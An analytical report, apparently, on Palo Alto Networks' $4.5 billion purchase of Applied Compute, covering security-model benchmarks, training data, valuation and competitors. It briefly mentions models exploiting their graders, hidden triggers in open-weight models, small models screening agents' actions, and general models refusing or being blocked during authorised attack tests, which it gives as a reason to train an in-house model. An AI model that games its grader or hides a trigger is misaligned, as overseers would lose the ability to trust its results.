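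The table compares the result with GPT-5 and with the general-purpose chat version of the same Llama model:

| Test | Cisco's model | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching software flaws to types of weakness | 75.3% | 72.8% | 53.1% |
| The same task with recent flaws | 70.4% | 70.1% | 47.3% |
| Knowledge of threats | 69.1% | 81.9% | 60.7% |
| Reasoning about threats in several steps | 41.1% | 64.3% | 33.5% |
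| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 72.5% | 88.8% | 74.9% |

Training raised the score for classifying flaws by more than 20 points over the general Llama model and let a very small model match GPT-5. On recent flaws, though, Cisco's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 2.5 points to 0.3, so part of the larger lead may have come from familiarity with older material.

GPT-5 did better on eight of the ten security tests, and its biggest lead was in reasoning about threats. This is a problem for Arora's plan, because he told analysts that AI security models would need reasoning abilities "on par with the frontier", and a model of this size doesn't have them. Palo Alto Networks could train a much larger open-weight model instead, but it would then lose much of the advantage in cost and speed.

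*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger specialised model, an open model with 80 billion weights that SuperIntel post-trained to find flaws in code. In SuperIntel's own test on 150 samples, it had an F1 score of 0.873, against 0.833 for the best general model, OpenAI's Codex 5.3. It wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe samples, while the general models flagged between 15% and 46%.

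The lead over Codex looks smaller in absolute numbers. Of the 72 safe samples, SuperIntel's model wrongly flagged 7 and Codex flagged 11, a difference that could easily be chance. SuperIntel's model also missed 12 of the 78 real flaws, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed 7. A company might prefer SuperIntel's model if it mainly wants to avoid false alarms, or Claude if missing a flaw would do more harm.

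The gap in speed was much larger. SuperIntel's model took 2.3 seconds per sample on average, and Opus 4.7 took 58. If checking an agent's action took about as long as checking a piece of code, an agent that made 20 tool calls would wait 46 seconds for SuperIntel's model and about 19 minutes for Opus 4.7. The comparison somewhat favours SuperIntel because it ran its own model on its own chip and reached the others over the internet. Even so, a check that delays every action probably needs a small model.

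The same study found a way to improve results without training. Dahiya and colleagues planted 118 flaws in five web applications. Anthropic's Claude Code found 36 with ordinary security tools, and 83 when it also had step-by-step procedures for each type of flaw. In another version of the system, in which ordinary code confirmed each flaw, swapping Claude for SuperIntel's own models made little difference to the number found. Palo Alto Networks employs many people who could write such procedures, and the company could use the procedures with rented models straight away.

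Price is a poor guide when choosing a general model to rent. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) combines security benchmark results for 71 models and finds almost no relationship between price and accuracy among those sold through an API. The rank correlation is 0.04, where 1 would mean that more expensive models were always more accurate. Many of the models are obsolete, and mixing results from different benchmarks could hide a real relationship. Still, a company should try several cheap existing models before paying to train its own.

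Investigating incidents remains harder. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 major models on investigative work, including sorting real alerts from false ones, and concluded in March that they still needed better reasoning and reliability. Newer models have probably closed some of that gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced the rivals in the Cisco and SuperIntel tests (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7) with stronger models. A specialised model that narrowly beat GPT-5 may well lose to GPT-6 Astra.

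These results support training small models for fast, repetitive decisions, such as classifying flaws or screening an agent's actions. They give little reason to train a model for complex investigations, where the company can rent a frontier model and improve its results with good procedures. If most of Arora's 35 uses involve fast, repetitive decisions, the research team could help a lot.

Refusals are another reason to train its own model. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five of SuperIntel's authorised attack tests, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked attempts to test Claude Opus 4.8. This is less of a problem for Palo Alto Networks, which has access to restricted models built for security work. But a model of its own would keep working if a provider changed its rules.

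### What could the company's incident data add?

Palo Alto Networks has data that general AI developers lack. Cortex takes in more than 20 petabytes of records a day from customers' systems. Nearly all of these records describe ordinary activity, and very few are labeled to show whether they were part of an attack. The most useful training examples would be complete investigations, including the first alert, each step the analyst took, the dead ends and the final verdict.

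Such records rarely become public. Dahiya and colleagues blame confidentiality agreements, customs for disclosing flaws and companies' wish to protect an advantage. Published accounts usually describe the attack that worked and leave out the failed attempts, which the researchers put at about 49 for every success. A model that learns mostly from successes may report flaws too readily, which could explain the general models' false alarms. Published accounts also include little context, though the same flaw can be far more serious at a bank than on a dating site.

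A fairly small number of well-documented incidents can be useful for testing AI investigators. *SIR-Bench* (2026) describes how researchers turned 129 anonymised incident patterns into 794 test cases by staging attacks to match the patterns and having experts check the findings. An agent gets no credit for repeating the alert, because the grader assumes nothing happened unless the agent finds further evidence. Palo Alto Networks could build a private evaluation this way before deciding which models to train.

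Using customers' data for training is harder. The records contain names, email addresses and login times, and European privacy law restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose. Contracts may restrict it further. A model trained on one bank's break-in might reveal details of it to another bank. Removing names and addresses reduces this risk, but it can remove the details that distinguish a normal event from a strange one.

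Arora's sales pitch makes this harder. He told analysts that companies want to keep their data and institutional judgement "inside their own four walls". Customers who choose open-weight models for that reason are probably the least willing to let a supplier pool their records.

The data also has gaps. It covers only the company's own customers, and many of the labels come from the company's existing products. If an old detection tool missed a kind of attack and nobody found it later, that attack will be labeled as normal in the records. A model trained on those labels would learn to miss it too.

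The company could get around some of these limits by asking customers for permission or by staging attacks on its own test networks. It could also train a separate adapter for each customer and keep it on that customer's systems. This should work well for learning normal activity, since every customer produces plenty of it. But most customers have few serious break-ins to learn from, so attack examples would still have to come from shared or staged data.

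## Is $4.5 billion a plausible price, and who competes for this business?

The price is about 45 times Applied Compute's annualised revenue. That is expensive for a company that has to pay for computing whenever a customer uses its service, but it could be reasonable if revenue grows tenfold by 2029, as Palo Alto Networks expects. Several larger companies sell much the same services, and some are also Applied Compute's customers or suppliers.

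### How high is the price?

The $4.5 billion price includes Applied Compute's cash and prepaid computing, which Dipak Golechha, Palo Alto Networks' chief financial officer, put at about $500 million on the company's November call. Much of the cash probably came from the $350 million Applied Compute had raised two weeks earlier. Excluding the $500 million, Palo Alto Networks is paying about $4 billion for the business, or 40 times revenue.

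The table compares this with other prices. The Chronosphere figures come from CTech's *After $25B CyberArk deal, Palo Alto spends $3.35B on Chronosphere*, and the August figures from Open Source For You's *Applied Compute In Talks For US$3 Billion Valuation*.

| Business | Price or valuation | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronosphere, November 2025 | $3.35 billion | over $160 million (ARR) | nearly 21 |
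| Applied Compute, funding talks in August 2026 | about $3 billion | about $50 million | 60 |
| Applied Compute, funding round in November 2026 | $3.25 billion | about $100 million | 33 |
| Applied Compute, sale price | $4.5 billion | about $100 million | 45 |
| Palo Alto Networks, at $337.16 a share | $277 billion | $14.5 billion (forecast) | 19 |

Palo Alto Networks is paying less per dollar of revenue than investors were discussing in August, because Applied Compute's revenue has doubled since then. If revenue doubled again before the deal closed, the price would be about 23 times revenue, close to Chronosphere's multiple.

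Chronosphere is an encouraging precedent. Golechha said ARR from this part of the business had grown about fourfold in a year. If it started at $160 million, it is now about $640 million, and Palo Alto paid only about five times that for Chronosphere. But roughly $100 million or more of the new ARR came from one frontier AI lab that switched from another supplier.

Palo Alto Networks is also paying with highly valued shares. They had gained 85% in 2026 before the results came out, according to Chowdhary. At the start-of-year price, the company would have needed nearly 25 million new shares instead of 13.3 million.

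Palo Alto Networks forecasts adjusted earnings of about $4.28 a share this year, so Applied Compute would have to earn about $57 million a year to stop the new shares from reducing that figure. Share buybacks would offset little of the dilution, because the company's $1 billion authorisation, listed by secwatch.observer, would cover about 3 million shares at the deal price.

### Can revenue grow tenfold by 2029?

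Palo Alto Networks expects Applied Compute to add more than $1 billion in ARR by its 2029 financial year, which ends in July 2029. That is about 32 months after the announcement, so revenue has to multiply each year by:

(1,000 / 100)^(12/32) ≈ 2.4

At this rate, revenue would double about every ten months. The last doubling took about three months, so growth could slow a lot and revenue would still meet the forecast. But going from $50 million to $100 million may have taken only a few large contracts, while reaching $1 billion will take many more.

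The table shows outcomes at different growth rates. The last column assumes that shareholders want a return of 12% a year, which would require the $4.5 billion to grow to about $6.1 billion by July 2029.

| Revenue multiplies each year by | ARR in July 2029 | Multiple of ARR needed for a 12% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $295 million | 21 |
| 2.0 | $635 million | 10 |
| 2.4 | $1.03 billion | 6 |
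| 3.0 | $1.87 billion | 3 |

If Applied Compute meets the forecast, six times ARR is a modest valuation for a business growing that quickly. If ARR grows 1.5 times a year instead, the company would need to be worth 21 times its ARR after growth had slowed sharply, which is unlikely. The multiple it needs is actually higher in every row, because the calculation leaves out losses and spending on data centres.

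If 200 of Palo Alto Networks' more than 70,000 customers each paid $5 million a year, that would bring in the $1 billion. At about $170,000 each, roughly the average for Prisma AIRS, it would take nearly 5,900 customers, or about 8% of the total. Fewer, larger contracts are more realistic for a service that includes training. Thomson Reuters, for example, spent about $40 million developing its own model.

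Palo Alto Networks has met a goal like this before. In its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Arora recalled setting a target in 2019 of $1 billion in revenue from newer security products by the 2022 financial year. The company ended that year with about $1.9 billion in ARR from those products. More recently, it added nearly $1 billion of this ARR in a single quarter.

Those were security products, though, sold to security teams the company already knew. The engineers who would use Applied Compute's platform often have different managers and budgets. Palo Alto Networks can still help by making a startup look like a safer supplier. Arora told analysts that a chief executive had texted him during the call, excited after meeting Applied Compute that morning. Arora thought such a customer would have worried about trusting a 100-person team with an important application.

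### How much of today's revenue will last?

Most of Palo Alto Networks' revenue is fairly predictable. Subscriptions and support made up $2.85 billion of its $3.44 billion revenue in the latest quarter, according to AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026). It also has $21 billion in signed contracts for products and services it has yet to deliver, equal to about a year and a half of revenue.

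Applied Compute has not published comparable figures. Its training projects end, though a customer may come back for another. Inference brings in money for as long as the customer uses the model, but customers own their weights, which attracts them to Applied Compute and also makes it easier to move the model to a cheaper host.

A few customers may account for much of the revenue. Applied Compute (2026) named six customers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, when it launched its platform, AC2, in August. The platform was then in private beta, open only to invited customers. If one customer supplied 30% of revenue and left, the remaining revenue would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, instead of 2.4-fold, to reach $1 billion on time. Microsoft and Nvidia are the most worrying of the six because both sell competing services and could do more of the work themselves.

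### What does "in the token flow" mean?

Arora wants Palo Alto Networks to earn more whenever its customers use more AI. Security companies have usually charged per employee or sold company-wide licences. Neither method works well with agents, because if 100 employees start running 1,000 agents, the supplier has far more activity to protect but still charges for the same 100 employees or the same single licence.

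Palo Alto Networks' SASE service, which connects staff to company systems and inspects their traffic in the cloud, carries about nine times as much traffic from agents as it did a year ago. The increase has brought in little extra money so far because customers' licences already include enough capacity. Arora expects to start charging for some of the extra traffic in six to nine months.

Prisma AIRS already charges by the token inspected, which is how Arora gets his estimate of 2% to 5% of token spending. Applied Compute could earn much more from the same customer by running the model. Suppose a customer spends $10 million a year on tokens:

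- Inspection brings in $200,000 to $500,000. At the company's overall gross margin of about 75%, that leaves $150,000 to $375,000 after direct costs.
- Hosting the model brings in the full $10 million. Even at a gross margin of only 20%, that leaves $2 million.

The drawback is that revenue falls when token prices do. After an 80% price cut like the one OpenAI made to Luna, the same customer would pay $2 million unless it used more tokens, and it would have to use five times as many to bring that back to $10 million. Arora thinks customers will do this, because each drop in cost makes new uses for agents worthwhile. He expects the industry's token revenue to pass $1 trillion by 2029. If he is wrong about how customers respond, a fixed subscription would have been safer to sell.

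### What is left after computing costs?

Applied Compute has not published its gross margin. If it kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing, the sale price would be about 112 times its yearly gross profit. A software company with a 75% margin that sold for the same 45 times revenue would be priced at 60 times gross profit.

The margin depends heavily on how much computing capacity goes unused. Suppose Applied Compute rents a chip for $2.60 an hour and charges customers $4. It keeps 35% of the price if customers pay for every hour, but nothing if they pay for only 65% of the hours. AC2 offers dedicated capacity, so some customers may pay for idle time. Arora also said Applied Compute has three-year contracts for computing capacity, which protect it if chip rents rise but commit it to paying even if demand is lower than expected.

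Palo Alto Networks expects the purchase to reduce its adjusted operating margin by up to one percentage point this financial year and up to two points the next, before the margin recovers in fiscal 2029. At a company this large, two points is a lot of money. If the existing business had revenue of $17.5 billion and a margin of 29.5% in fiscal 2028, and Applied Compute added $300 million in revenue, a combined margin of 27.5% would mean that Applied Compute was losing about $270 million a year.

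Even this understates the cost to shareholders, because adjusted figures leave out pay in shares, which the company may need to use to keep the researchers. In the latest quarter, Palo Alto Networks' adjusted operating margin was already far above its margin under standard accounting rules, at 30.7% compared with about 2.8%, according to AktienCheck. Acquisition costs accounted for part of the gap.

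### Could it become bigger than the security business?

Arora thinks Applied Compute could outgrow the security business, which would take more than $14.5 billion in yearly revenue. If Applied Compute reached $1 billion in July 2029 and kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would get there in about three more years. That revenue would be about 1.5% of a trillion-dollar token market. Open-weight models accounted for 14% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August. If their share of the whole market were the same, Applied Compute would need about a tenth of all spending on them.

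Palo Alto Networks has not yet planned to build nearly enough computing capacity for this. It wants at least 100 megawatts over three to five years and expects to spend less than $3 billion through fiscal 2030. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 2 kilowatts, 100 megawatts can run 50,000 chips. Renting that many at $2.60 an hour each would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

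That capacity is about right for a business with $1 billion or $2 billion in revenue. A $14.5 billion business would need roughly a gigawatt, unless most of its income came from training and supervision. Arora told John DiFucci, an analyst at the investment bank Guggenheim, that he would have to become a computing specialist if the company needed gigawatts. His prediction could come true, but the company has so far committed only to something much smaller.

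### Who else trains and hosts open-weight models?

Companies can already get most of what Applied Compute sells from larger or better-funded suppliers. The services below had all launched by the end of 2025 and have probably expanded since.

| Company | Training | Hosting | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on open-weight models | Bedrock and SageMaker | Filters, access controls and private connections |
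| Microsoft | Fine-tuning of selected open-weight models | Foundry | Detection of prompt injection, alerts about threats |
| Google | Fine-tuning of open-weight models | Vertex AI | Filters for prompts and answers, private networks |
| Nvidia | Software for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Packaged models for customers to run | Software for adding filters |
| Together AI | Fine-tuning, with adapters or all weights | Shared or dedicated chips | Outside audits of its systems |
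| Fireworks | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Shared or dedicated chips | Outside audits of its systems |
| Thinking Machines | Adapters, trained with the customer's own code | Limited, but customers can download the adapter | Mostly left to the customer |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on some closed models | OpenAI keeps the weights | OpenAI's own filters |

Databricks is another strong competitor, since it trains custom models, hosts open-weight ones and already stores many companies' data. Google and Amazon have also let customers tune some of their closed models.

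Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell to ordinary companies most easily, because a customer can add an open-weight model to an existing cloud contract without moving its data or approving a new supplier. They could also reduce Applied Compute's margin. Arora said that Palo Alto Networks uses a lot of computing from Amazon and Google, and the company plans to keep buying capacity from cloud partners. If Google cuts the price of hosting an open-weight model but not the rent on its chips, Applied Compute has to match the lower price while its costs stay the same.

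Applied Compute's advantage is its engineers' expertise. Cloud companies mainly sell tools, and customers still have to know how to build a grader and how to notice when a model is exploiting it. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has similar expertise, but its Tinker service is for researchers who want to write their own training code. A hospital or a manufacturer is more likely to need Applied Compute's engineers. However, hiring skilled engineers quickly is much harder than adding chips, and Amazon and OpenAI also send engineers to work with large customers.

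Investors have put high prices on other companies in this market. Together AI raised $800 million in July at a valuation of $8.3 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*, 2026). Modal, one of Applied Compute's suppliers, raised $750 million in October at a valuation of $15.75 billion (Deutscher, *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation*, 2026). These valuations make $4.5 billion look less unusual, but all of them could be too high if investors are overestimating the same market.

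Larger companies have also been entering this business through acquisitions. Gillin reports that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August for $7.5 billion. If Sacra's estimate of $140 million a year is close to OpenRouter's revenue at the time, Stripe paid about 54 times revenue, more than Palo Alto Networks is paying. OpenRouter helps companies choose among models and handles the payments, but doesn't train models for them. It therefore competes with Applied Compute's Shift-1 router and Palo Alto Networks' Portkey gateway.

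Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face in September, for nearly $13 billion, may matter more. Zeus Kerravala, principal analyst at ZK Research, wrote that most companies in practice use Hugging Face to test, tune and deploy open-weight models. Industry analysts often have technology suppliers as clients, but the site hosts over 3 million models, which supports his view. Nvidia can now offer training software and computing to companies while they are still choosing a model, before many of them have heard of Applied Compute.

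Nvidia also supplies the chips and buys Applied Compute's services, and it invested in the company's November round. The sale brings Nvidia a quick profit on that investment, at least on paper. Nvidia earns money from chips whichever company hosts the model, so it has some reason to help Applied Compute grow as well as to compete with it.

### Does no large provider offer open-weight models securely?

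According to Riley, Palo Alto Networks says no large provider currently delivers open-weight models securely. If "securely" means encryption, access controls, private networks and prompt filters, the claim is wrong, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer these. These protections don't remove every risk. In particular, they can't guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger, but Palo Alto Networks can't guarantee that either.

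Palo Alto Networks' partnership with Google is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it would combine Prisma AIRS with Google Cloud's AI services so customers could develop and use AI securely. SecurityWeek reported that the two companies were building Prisma AIRS into the tools Google offers developers. Google also hosts open-weight models on Vertex AI, so a Google customer can use one with protection from Palo Alto Networks, without Applied Compute.

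The claim is easier to defend if it refers to a single supplier that trains a customer's model, runs it and trains a supervisory model to watch it. None of the services in the table was clearly sold as that combination, but Palo Alto Networks doesn't sell it yet either. Arora told analysts that Applied Compute would come with a security capability "in the future". Applied Compute promised 99.9% availability in its August announcement but mentioned security only in a reference to access controls.

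Chowdhary reports that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 assessed the security of Applied Compute's platform before the purchase. That is a sensible check, but Unit 42 works for the buyer, which has not published the results. Outside tests comparing the finished product with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be better evidence for the claim.

### How did investors and analysts react?

Palo Alto Networks' shares rose nearly 10% in regular trading on 18 November, before the announcement. They gained roughly another 7% to 9% afterwards, depending on when reporters checked the price. Alongside the deal, the company published quarterly results that included a revenue forecast for the year about $375 million above analysts' expectations.

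The deal was too small to show up clearly beside that news. At $337.16 a share, an 8% rise is worth about $22 billion, nearly five times the price of Applied Compute. Even if investors had considered the startup worthless, that alone should have lowered the shares by about 1.6%. Still, the rise suggests that they weren't alarmed. When the company announced the Chronosphere purchase a year earlier, along with revenue close to forecasts, its shares fell more than 3% after hours. CTech reports that analysts blamed the price and the decision to announce another deal before completing the CyberArk purchase.

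Analysts on the November call were polite, but not all were enthusiastic. Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs thought Applied Compute fitted Arora's plan to get into the token flow. DiFucci called the purchase "so different from what you do today in a lot of ways" and asked about Arora's experience with computing, though he added that the company's bold moves had mostly been right so far. The analysts all work for banks that may want business from Palo Alto Networks and depend on its executives for access, so even their mild doubts deserve attention.

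Fatima Boolani of Citi raised the most serious concern, that by selling training and inference, Palo Alto Networks may start competing with its own customers and partners. The company has been able to protect any supplier's AI systems, a position she compared to Switzerland's neutrality. Arora replied that the company should first "make sure your Apple product works well", meaning that one supplier should provide all the parts and make them work together.

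Apple's approach has made a lot of money, but Palo Alto Networks has more to lose from upsetting other AI companies. The frontier lab that moved to Chronosphere brought in roughly as much annual recurring revenue as all of Applied Compute earns in a year. If that lab also sells models to businesses, Palo Alto Networks will soon be competing with one of its largest customers.
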